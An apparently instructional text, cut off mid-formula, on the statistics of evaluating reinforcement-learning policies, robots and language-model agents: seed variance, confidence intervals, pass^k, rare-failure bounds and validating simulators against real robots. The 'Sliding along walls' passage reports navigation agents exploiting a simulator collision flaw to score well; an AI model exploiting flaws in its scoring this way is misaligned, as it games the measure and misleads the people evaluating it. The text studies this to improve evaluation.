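Suppose a company trains the cup robot with five random seeds and tests each of the five policies 10 times in each of 20 unseen kitchens. Besides the quality of the learning algorithm, four things affect the 1,000 results:

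- The training seed determines the network's starting weights and the random actions the agent tries while learning, so each seed produces a different policy.
- Some kitchens are harder than others.
- The same policy in the same kitchen sometimes grasps the cup and sometimes knocks it over.
- Somebody chose the learning rate and other settings, and another choice would have produced different policies.

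If the settings stay fixed, the standard error of the average success rate, which is its typical distance from the true average, is roughly

SE = √(σ²_seed / S + σ²_kitchen / K + σ²_chance / (S × K × R))

for S seeds, K kitchens and R attempts by each policy in each kitchen. Each σ is the standard deviation due to one cause. Suppose these are 10 percentage points for seeds, 8 for kitchens and 40 for the luck of a single attempt. The standard error is then 5.0 points. Ten times as many attempts would reduce it only to 4.8, while five more seeds would reduce it to 3.7. The 1,000 attempts look like a large sample, but a claim about the algorithm rests on only five policies.

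A company that has already chosen one policy to install can ignore the variation between training seeds. If it tests that policy 50 times in each of the 20 kitchens, the standard error is 2.2 points.

| Claim | What the runs must vary |
|---|---|
| This policy works in this kitchen | Attempts |
| This policy works in kitchens of this kind | Attempts and kitchens |
| This algorithm learns the task better than that one | Attempts, kitchens and training seeds |
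| This algorithm will be better for people who choose their own settings | All of these, and the settings |

The formula assumes that no policy does unusually well or badly in particular kitchens. To check this, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests a variance component analysis, which splits the total variation by source. The analysis can show that an apparent difference between two agents comes from a few tasks that suit one of them.

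### Two groups of five seeds

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a standard algorithm, TRPO, ten times on the HalfCheetah task, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016, meaning chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

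Some of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five are bound to look extreme, so the p-value shouldn't be taken too literally. But if a researcher had labelled one group "our method", it would have looked like a clear improvement. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Settings and software mattered at least as much. PPO averaged 2,201 on HalfCheetah with one network size and −1,180 with a larger one. Three published implementations of TRPO averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 with the same network. A reported win over TRPO therefore depends partly on which implementation the researchers used and whether they tuned it as carefully as their own method.

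Fixing the seed makes an experiment repeatable but doesn't show how the algorithm usually performs. In *GzDRL* (2026), a tool for training agents in a robot simulator, five PPO runs with the same seed produced identical learning curves, while the curves from five runs with different seeds varied widely.

A trained policy's score also varies between test episodes, so using more training seeds doesn't remove the need for enough test episodes. *Let's Play Again* (2019) was, as far as its authors knew, the first study of how much a single trained Atari agent's score varies.

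### A hundred runs of five algorithms

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) measured how far small samples had misled researchers who used Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Most papers had trained each algorithm three or five times and reported its median score across games. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see what a paper might have reported.

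The medians varied so much that some published figures were far above or below the algorithm's typical score. The algorithm DER was probably better than OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher. Even two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could differ by 20%.

Some papers had also changed how they scored agents. CURL's developers reported the best score during training instead of the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL, which had seemed better.

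"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends replacing the median with the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of all the scores. Suppose scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average person, and an algorithm plays two games four times each. It scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on one and 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 9.0 on the other. The ordinary mean is 1.6, mostly because of the 9.0. The IQM leaves out the two lowest and two highest scores and averages the rest, which gives 0.575.

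They also recommend reporting a range, which they calculate with a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game, draw as many scores as there were runs, at random, from that game's own scores. The same score may come up more than once.
2. Calculate the IQM of all the drawn scores together.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% confidence interval.

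"Stratified" means that the method resamples each game's scores separately, so every game appears in every sample. With ten runs on each of the 26 games, or 260 scores in total, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. With three runs per game, they were too narrow. The intervals account only for random variation between runs, not for how the results might change with a different set of games.

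When Agarwal and colleagues applied these methods to other benchmarks, many reported improvements became doubtful. On Procgen, for example, one method that its developers had presented as better than another had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating it on a randomly chosen game.

The IQM suits comparisons of typical performance, but it ignores the worst quarter of the runs, which are the ones that matter for the helicopter that should never crash.

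### Eight successes out of ten

A real robot rarely gets hundreds of runs. Suppose policy A fetches the cup in 8 of 10 trials and policy B in 6 of 10. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a success rate p measured over n trials, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A's true success rate could be from about 49% to 94%, and B's from 31% to 83%. Two such intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Here it runs from about 19 points in B's favour to 52 points in A's. The evaluator therefore can't conclude from these results that either policy is better, or that they are equally good. If the true rates are 80% and 60%, the evaluator would need about 80 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

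### Stopping early

Running trials in batches of ten and checking after each batch whether the results are clear enough to stop raises the risk of a false positive, because each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference. If two policies are equally good and the evaluator applies a 5% significance test after each of ten batches, the chance of finding a false difference at some point is about 19%.

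A sequential test accounts for repeated checks of the results. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP, which compares two robot policies. The evaluator first chooses a maximum length, such as 50 trials per policy, and an acceptable chance of a false result, such as 5%. STEP divides the 5% equally over the 50 trials, so the permitted chance of a false result rises by 0.1 percentage points with each trial. For every possible score, such as seven successes to two after eight trials each, it calculates how likely that score would be if the policies were equally good. It then marks as many scores as possible as stopping points while keeping the total chance of a false result within the limit reached so far. STEP does all of this before the first trial, so during the test the evaluator only has to look up the current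 score.

Snyder and colleagues tried it on results from real robots.

| Comparison | Success rates | Maximum trials each | STEP's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a spill, familiar or unfamiliar objects | 80% and 28% | 50 | After 8 trials each |
| The same comparison | 80% and 28% | 500 | After 13 |
| Folding a towel, longer or shorter training | 92% and 56% | 50 | After 19 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, fewer or more distracting objects | 68% and 59% | 100 | None |

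Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 added only a few trials when the gap between policies was large, so evaluators can set a high maximum. For the carrot task, Snyder and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a gap of nine points would take a maximum of about 500 trials per policy, whereas robot researchers typically run 10 to 60.

STEP requires independent trials and results that are simply success or failure. It also answers only the question of which policy is better. After eight trials each, the size of the difference is still very uncertain, so an evaluator who needs a success rate should continue. (Adding simulated trials can reduce the number of real ones.)

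### Repeated runs of a software agent

Developers of language-model agents usually release one trained model, so testers don't need to average over training seeds. The tasks take the place of the kitchens. Chance within a run can still change the score a great deal. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. They repeated the benchmark ten times for each combination, at two levels of randomness. The best and worst of ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points after running the benchmark once.

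Setting a model's temperature to zero should make it choose the most likely next token every time, but runs still varied because servers round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In one example, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "search for" and the other with "check". They went on to use different commands, and only one solved the problem.

For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ between two agents, at the usual 5% level, each agent needs about

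n = 16σ² / δ²

runs of the whole benchmark, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 points, so a 5-point difference takes about two runs, a 2-point difference nine and a 1-point difference 36. Smaller benchmarks vary more. With 50 similar tasks instead of 500, σ would be about 4.7 points, and a 2-point difference would take about 90 runs.

More runs can't make up for having too few tasks. If an agent solves about half of all problems of a certain kind, the choice of which 500 to include can shift its score by up to 4 points either way, however many times the agent attempts each one. The choice matters less when two agents attempt the same tasks, because hard tasks usually lower both scores.

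### At least once, on average, or every time

Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Evaluators use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k because a company needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time.

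| Agent | Average success | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 80% | 99% | 51% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks and never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With four successes in five runs, there are ten ways to choose three runs. Four of those groups contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. All ten contain at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%. The evaluator then averages over tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these formulas are valid only if an attempt leaves the outside world as it was for the next one. If the agent deletes a customer's record in its first attempt, a second attempt without a reset is a different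 task.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, was only about 25%. Newer agents still show large gaps between these two measures in *E-Bench* (2026), which tests tool use in real products.

| Agent and benchmark | Attempts | At least one success | Average | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
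| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-Bench Verified | 5 | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-Bench Verified | 5 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |
| Kimi-K3, E-Bench | 3 | 87.6% | 73.8% | 58.8% |

If Kimi-K3 had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^3 would be about 40%. The actual figure is higher because the model, like GPT-5 on METR's tasks, solves some tasks reliably.

Pass@k suits work that is easy to check. For example, a programmer with good tests can let an agent try five times and keep a version that passes. The average is enough when each failure does little harm and only the total matters.

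For a job that an agent repeats unattended, such as a nightly stock report, pass^k is the right measure, with k set to the number of repeats before anyone checks the results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be useful if a person reviews its work and catches its mistakes. Without a reviewer, every failure takes effect, so the standard must be higher. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but consistency remained low. Froger and colleagues found that in long sessions the share of tasks solved in every run fell even when the average hardly changed.

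Pass^k measures success over repeated attempts at the same task. If the agent gets a different, randomly chosen task each night, both agents in the invented table have a 51% chance of three successes in a row. The second agent is better only if its owner gives it just the tasks it reliably completes.

Consistency is of little use if an agent consistently fails. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash scored zero on both pass@3 and pass^3 because it failed every attempt.

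### No failures in 300 runs

Some failures are too serious to tolerate even once in a thousand runs. If a policy fails with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper 95% confidence limit on p of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. A single failure in those 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test.

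*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no more deadly than that. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

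Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven nearly the smaller distance. Their software is not purely a product of reinforcement learning, but the same statistics apply to any driver. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. That distance is long enough to compare injury crashes but not deaths, because human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over the same distance.

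On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that several cars had driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

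The crash figures and the ban are consistent. The 82% is an average over all of Waymo's driving, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company's cars could use freeways in only five of 13 operating areas. Freeway construction zones probably make up a tiny share of the miles, so even a high failure rate there would hardly change the average. An injury count also leaves out a car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody. Cars that run the same software may all make the same mistake, so their miles are not fully independent.

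### Looking for failures

Evaluators can learn more from each run by concentrating on situations where failure is likely. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this with a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated racing car. The typical humanoid agent trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes and then fell about once in 110,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, a tester who chose starting positions at random would need more episodes than the training took.

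An agent fails much more often early in training, which provides plenty of failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on those early attempts to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. They then tested the finished agent where the predicted chance was highest. Finding a fall typically took 33 episodes instead of 110,000, and finding a car crash took 5 instead of 1,000.

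Picking hard cases makes the agent look worse than it is, so the evaluator has to correct for the choice when estimating a failure rate:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ w(x) × failure(x), summed over the n test runs

Here failure(x) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it didn't. The weight w(x) is how common starting condition x is in use, divided by how common it was in the test. Suppose 1% of the cup robot's trips are on wet floors, but the evaluator runs 500 of 1,000 test trips on them. Each wet-floor failure then has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If the robot fails on 50 of the wet trips and none of the dry ones, its estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1%. In 1,000 ordinary trips, it would have met a wet floor about ten times and failed about once, too few failures to base an estimate on.

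Uesato and colleagues needed about 15,000 episodes with this kind of weighting to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. Random testing needed about 510,000. For the car, the weighted method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000.

The method works well only if the finished agent fails in roughly the same situations as its earlier versions. Otherwise the search may focus on the wrong situations and the estimate may be too low. For example, the cup robot's 500 dry trips without a failure still allow, by the rule of three, a failure rate as high as 0.6% on dry floors, six times the estimate for all floors. Evaluators should therefore keep some ordinary random tests. Uesato and colleagues also tested both of their agents in simulators, where a tester can choose any starting position and let the agent crash as often as necessary.

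### When enough runs cost too much

Jordan and colleagues argue that researchers often lack the compute to rank algorithms properly. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks to learn the true results almost exactly. They then drew smaller samples from these runs to see how often an evaluator would get the right answer.

When every task counted equally, the usual bootstrap intervals weren't reliable with fewer than about 100 seeds per algorithm and task. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds. It took even more when the tasks were weighted so that no algorithm could win merely because the weighting favoured it. These tasks run quickly, but many modern environments take hours per run.

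As an alternative, Jordan and colleagues propose "scientific testing", which uses controlled experiments to find out how an algorithm works. In one example, an agent explored four connected rooms with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. They compared giving the agent a bonus for unfamiliar actions with starting it in rarely visited places. Starting it in rarely visited places improved its decisions over more of the rooms, which a ranking by final score would not have shown. If a researcher can do only one long run, they suggest saving the agent partway through, trying each exploration method briefly from that point and comparing what changes.

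They would still use benchmarks to check that an idea works outside a small experiment, but not as the only evidence for it. In their survey of 144 experimental papers from a leading 2022 conference, 91% included benchmarks and 35% included scientific tests.

Jordan and colleagues needed so many runs largely because of the question they chose. Finding the best of eight algorithms is hard when several are nearly equal, but then the choice between them often matters little. Large differences take far fewer runs to detect, as Snyder and colleagues showed with eight trials. Agarwal and colleagues also got reliable intervals from ten runs per game, using the IQM and 26 games. Jordan and colleagues had fewer tasks and used the mean because they wanted bad runs to count. So an evaluator who cares about typical performance can use far fewer runs than one who cares about the worst performance.

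This reply doesn't justify claiming a small improvement from five seeds, and Jordan and colleagues are right that papers that do so should soften their claims. Scientific tests need enough runs too, and Jordan and colleagues used 100 for each method in their own experiment. Such tests can show why an algorithm explores well, but not how often the finished policy will drop a cup, which somebody deciding whether to install a robot needs to know. Measuring that takes repeated trials of one policy, without retraining it.

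## Predicting real-world performance from simulators and logs

A person testing a real robot has to put the objects back after every attempt, while a simulator can run thousands of attempts overnight. Logs of past use take even less work, because the data has already been collected. Either can replace some real trials if the evaluator first checks how closely the results match those from the real robot.

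### Checking a simulator against a real robot

Evaluators can check a simulator as they would a new thermometer, by comparing it with one they trust. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose several policies, including some of similar quality, since those are the ones a team will struggle to choose between.
2. Run exactly the same trained policies in the simulator and on the real robot.
3. Pair the starting conditions, so that every real attempt has a simulated counterpart with the objects in the same places.
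4. Use the same definition of success in both.
5. Compare the success rates, then compare the order in which they put the policies.

Pairing simulated and real trials by starting position prevents either set from getting easier starts by luck, but matching the positions takes some care. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) laid a picture of each simulated starting position over the live camera image, and an operator moved the real objects until the two matched.

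The last step has two parts because a simulator can rank policies correctly but get their success rates wrong. For example, three policies might succeed 80%, 60% and 30% of the time in the real world but 40%, 30% and 15% of the time in simulation. A team using the simulator to choose between them would pick the right one, but a team using it to decide whether the best one is good enough to install would be badly misled.

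Researchers usually report the Pearson correlation between the simulated scores x and the real scores y:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies. The correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, so the simulator that halves every success rate has a correlation of 1.

Many also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how much a wrong order would cost. For each pair of policies, the violation is zero if the simulator puts them in the right order. Otherwise it is the difference between their real scores:

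violation(i, j) = |yᵢ − yⱼ| if the order is wrong, and 0 if it is right

MMRV = (1/N) × Σ (largest violation involving policy i), summed over the N policies

| Policy | Real score | Simulated score | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

In this example, a team that relied on the simulator would install B, which fails twice as often as A, even though the correlation (about 0.80) and the MMRV (0.4 / 3, or about 0.13) both look good.

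A simulator can also get a low MMRV because every policy fails in it. If all three policies scored zero in simulation, the usual formula would count each tie only against the worse policy of the pair, giving an MMRV of 0.23. A simulator that exactly reversed the true order would get 0.43. Zhang, Sha and colleagues saw this problem with IsaacLab, a general-purpose simulator they used for comparison. On a rope task, its MMRV was a moderate 0.27, partly because almost every policy failed in simulation, but its correlation was only 0.24. Readers therefore need the policies' scores as well as the MMRV and correlation.

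### Sliding along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian et al., 2020), an early test of this kind, compared how nine navigation policies performed in a real laboratory and in a virtual copy built from a 3D scan. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18 with the simulator settings from a 2019 research competition.

The main cause was a flaw in how the simulator handled collisions. Agents that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping, and they had learned to use this to take shortcuts through spaces that a real robot couldn't pass through. The competition had therefore been ranking agents partly by how well they exploited the flaw. Changing the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.84.

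Reinforcement learning makes a policy more likely to exploit flaws in its simulator, because training reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward. A policy trained in a different simulator, or on real data, has had no chance to learn the flaws of the simulator used to test it. Evaluators should therefore be especially suspicious of results when a policy is trained and tested in the same simulator. This applies outside robotics too, for example to the heating controllers in Building2Building, which are trained and scored in EnergyPlus.

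SIMPLER, which Xuanlin Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, applied the same idea to robot arms whose policies had trained on real data. Its developers placed simulated objects in front of a photograph of the real scene, as with a green screen, and adjusted the simulated arm until it responded to commands as the real one did. SIMPLER's rankings of policies matched real-world rankings well, and the paper also introduced the MMRV metric. However, Zhang, Sha and colleagues point out that the green-screen method doesn't suit a camera mounted on the robot's wrist, because the background has to change as the arm moves.

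### Simulators built from scans

Newer simulators solve this with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Software fits the blobs to a video of the scene and can then draw the view from any position, including the robot's wrist.

Zhang, Sha and colleagues scanned a robot's workspace with a phone, then adjusted the scan's colours to match the robot's cameras. They modelled soft objects as many small masses joined by springs, and tuned the springs using a video of a person handling the object. The robot's three tasks were to pack a plush sloth into a tight box, thread a rope through a clip, and push a T-shaped block into position. The researchers tested four kinds of policy, saving copies called checkpoints at several points during training.

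The simulator was useful for choosing between checkpoints. One policy for packing the sloth did best after 5,000 training steps and much worse at the last checkpoint, after 7,000, both in simulation and on the real robot.

They also took the commands from real attempts and replayed them in the simulator. The policy didn't see the simulated images, so any difference had to come from the physics or the starting position. The simulated outcome matched the real one in about 79% of attempts with the sloth, 87% with the rope and 91% with the block. A simulator can therefore predict the average over many attempts well but still be wrong about a fair number of individual ones.

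Building such a scene by hand is slow, so other groups have automated it. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) starts from one ordinary video. It finds each object, generates a 3D model of it, works out its position, and uses a vision-language model to estimate its weight and friction. This takes about five minutes per object. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 360-degree photograph of a room and can join several rooms into a house. In one such copy of a real building, a navigation policy found its target in 12 of 20 simulated attempts and 10 of 20 real ones, a difference small enough to be chance with so few attempts.

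### Video models in place of physics

A learned world model predicts what a robot's cameras will show next, given recent images and the robot's next action. It learns this from recordings of robots, so nobody has to write down the physics or model the objects. To test a policy, the evaluator gives it a starting image. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next image, and the policy uses that image to choose its next action. This repeats until the attempt ends, without a physical robot or conventional simulator.

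In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a separate world model for each task on about 600 short recordings, which took one person around six hours to collect. The recordings mostly show robots playing with the objects rather than doing the task properly. That probably helps, because a world model trained only on successful attempts would be poor at predicting what a failed grasp looks like.

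The main difficulty is that errors build up. In ordinary training, the model predicts each image from real earlier ones, but in use it predicts from images it generated itself, so a slightly misshapen cup may become more misshapen with every step. Wang, Syed and colleagues added a little noise to the earlier images during training so that the model learned to cope with imperfect ones. Their model then ran for more than ten minutes without breaking down, producing 15 small images per second on one consumer graphics card.

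In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) dealt with the same problem by letting the model generate some of its own earlier images during training. If all the earlier images are generated, the recorded action may no longer fit what they show. For example, the recording might show a gripper lifting a cup that has drifted out of reach in the generated version. They therefore mixed in steps based on the real recording, which kept the model responsive to the robot's actions.

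Generated attempts still have to be judged for success. Jeon and colleagues used GPT-4o to score each video from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. They told it to check the wrist camera's view for video faults, such as a vanishing object, and to judge progress from the two fixed cameras. A policy could then get credit for picking up the right object even if a fault in the video later made the object disappear.

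Jeon and colleagues compared the results with RoboArena, a ranking based on tests with real robots. People at several institutions run two policies from the same starting position, without knowing which is which, and judge which did better. The robots are all of one type, DROID, but the rooms, objects and tasks vary. Jeon and colleagues took the opening images from these tests and generated 4,186 attempts by eight of the policies RoboArena had tested, using about 100 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

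The table compares the main results for these five systems.

| System | Policies | Tasks | Real trials | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian splatting (Zhang, Sha and colleagues) | 4 kinds, 43 checkpoints | 3 | About 900 | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| SimFoundry (Ranawaka and colleagues) | 5 on four tasks, 3 on the others | 7 | – | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| WorldComposer (Lu and colleagues) | 4 kinds | 3 | 960 | 0.91 | – |
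| Interactive World Simulator (Wang, Syed and colleagues) | 4 kinds, several checkpoints | 4 | 20 per policy and task | Strong, shown as a graph | – |
| RoboWorld (Jeon and colleagues) | 8 | Many, from RoboArena | The RoboArena ranking | 0.99 | – |

The rates are less accurate than the order. In the Interactive World Simulator, policies scored slightly too high on three of the four tasks.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

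Four or five policies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.91 across five policies has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.99. RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989 across eight policies is much more precise, with an interval from about 0.94 to just under 1.

The correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose four policies succeed 90%, 88%, 86% and 10% of the time in the real world, and score 70%, 75%, 80% and 10% in simulation. The simulator ranks the three good policies in reverse order, but the correlation is still about 0.99 because it scores the worst policy far below the others. The MMRV is only 0.025, which is fair in a way, since choosing the policy with the best simulation score would lower real-world success by just four percentage points. But this simulator would not help a developer who is trying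 to improve a policy by a few points at a time.

RoboWorld illustrates how much wide differences between policies can contribute to a high correlation. Jeon and colleagues edited the opening images so that the robot appeared to be in a spacecraft, a mine tunnel, an operating room and other unusual places. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the same RoboArena ranking. They suggest that their method could be used to evaluate robots before sending them to such places, but nobody ran a real robot in a spacecraft or a mine. The result shows that policies that did well in ordinary rooms also did well in the edited videos, which could happen even if the videos misrepresented how things move in a mine.

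Averaging over tasks can hide large errors. WorldComposer's correlation of 0.91 comes from success rates averaged over three tasks. The table shows the results for one policy, SmolVLA, with unfamiliar rooms and objects.

| Task | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Setting out tableware | 40% | 55% |
| Opening a microwave | 44% | 75% |
| Folding a cloth | 38% | 5% |
| Average | 41% | 45% |

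The average is almost right because the simulator's success rates were too low for the rigid objects and far too high for the cloth. Without averaging, the correlation across Lu and colleagues' 48 pairs of success rates drops to about 0.80. Some of that drop comes from chance, since each real-world rate is based on only 20 attempts, but chance can't explain the difference between 38% and 5%. Anyone who wanted a robot to fold laundry would need to look at the cloth results alone.

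WorldComposer's comparison also breaks the rule about using the same policies. The simulated scores come from policies trained on 100 simulated demonstrations per task, and the real scores from policies trained on 50 real ones. The correlation therefore shows that the same learning methods tend to do well in simulation and in the real world, but not that the simulator can predict how a particular trained policy will perform.

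Finally, developers tend to choose tasks that their simulators can handle. SimFoundry's scenes, for example, are limited to objects on a table, and its developers gave the harder tasks only to policies with extra training, so that the success rates wouldn't all be zero. These choices are sensible for a first test, but a correlation measured on table-top tasks is no evidence that a simulator can predict how well a robot will do other tasks, such as mopping floors.

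### What raises agreement

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators using the same five policies and nine matched tasks, with 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. The researchers changed the images, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects, and measured how well each simulator predicted the real results. The measures include rank correlation, which is the Pearson correlation between the policies' positions in the simulated and real rankings.

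| Simulator | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| REALM, after a little extra training of the policies | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

SIMPLER did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, which used other robots and tasks. A good result in one setting evidently doesn't carry over to another, so a team should repeat the check with its own robot. The results behind the averages also vary a lot. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly when the instructions changed, but its rank correlation was zero when the images changed.

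The researchers also checked whether each simulator had the right weak points. For every policy, they rated a change from 0 to 1:

sensitivity = (best success rate − success rate with this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate)

The best and worst rates are taken across all the changes, so the most harmful change gets a 1. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects did the most harm, followed by new layouts. REALM showed the same pattern. In VLA-Arena, new layouts did by far the most harm, so a team relying on it would have worked on layouts when unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem on the real robot.

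The study attributes REALM's better results to its realism. That is plausible, but the three simulators also differ in many other ways. The policies' real-world ranking is uncertain too, because each policy made only about 45 real attempts for each kind of change, and a success rate from 45 attempts is typically off by about seven percentage points. The researchers warn against treating their results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

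Zhang, Sha and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they deliberately made one simulator worse. Removing the colour adjustment lowered the correlation on the block-pushing task from 0.92 to 0.53, and removing the individually tuned springs lowered the correlation for packing the sloth from 0.94 to 0.69. But changing the friction in the block-pushing task made almost no difference. The parts of a simulator that must be realistic therefore depend on the task, and an evaluator can identify them by degrading one part at a time.

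Exact copies of the objects may matter less. Practical Recipe replaced a banana in one REALM task with a carrot, a cucumber and three other objects. The policies' success rates changed, but their ranking stayed the same. The test covered only one task, and all five replacements were roughly banana-shaped.

A policy trained on real images may fail in a simulator only because the simulated images look unfamiliar, and such a failure doesn't show how it would perform in a real kitchen. Training each policy briefly on simulated demonstrations reduced this problem, and ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies became so used to the simulated tasks that changes affected them less realistically than with no extra training. The researchers found the best number by comparing the simulated results with real ones, so a team using ten demonstrations on new tasks would need to check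 that the number still works.

This extra training also affects comparisons between simulators. Ranawaka and colleagues report that SimFoundry's correlation was more than 0.59 higher than that of PolaRiS, an earlier system, when both systems skipped the extra training. PolaRiS normally includes a short round of it. The comparison shows that SimFoundry needs less preparation, but not how much higher its correlation would be if each system were used as intended.

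Giving partial credit is an easier way to improve predictions. When Ranawaka and colleagues scored the separate stages of each task, their average correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.95. RoboWorld's rank correlation with RoboArena was 0.97 with scores from 0 to 5, but 0.92 when each attempt counted only as a success or failure. The plain success rate is still worth reporting, because a policy can earn high partial credit even if it nearly always drops the cup at the last moment.

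### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

A simulator with a known error can still be useful. Suppose the cup robot succeeds in 75% of 1,000 simulated trips. The evaluator picks 50 of those trips at random and repeats them with the real robot, which succeeds in 66% of them. In simulation, it had succeeded in 76% of the same 50. The simulator was too generous by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 65%:

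estimate = average of all simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trips

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula in a method called SureSim, which also calculates a confidence interval. The real trials measure the simulator's error, so the interval is valid however bad the simulator is, though a bad simulator makes it wider.

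Whether the method saves any real trials depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trips. With a very large number of simulated trips, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the paired differences. If real and simulated scores vary by the same amount and have a correlation of ρ, then

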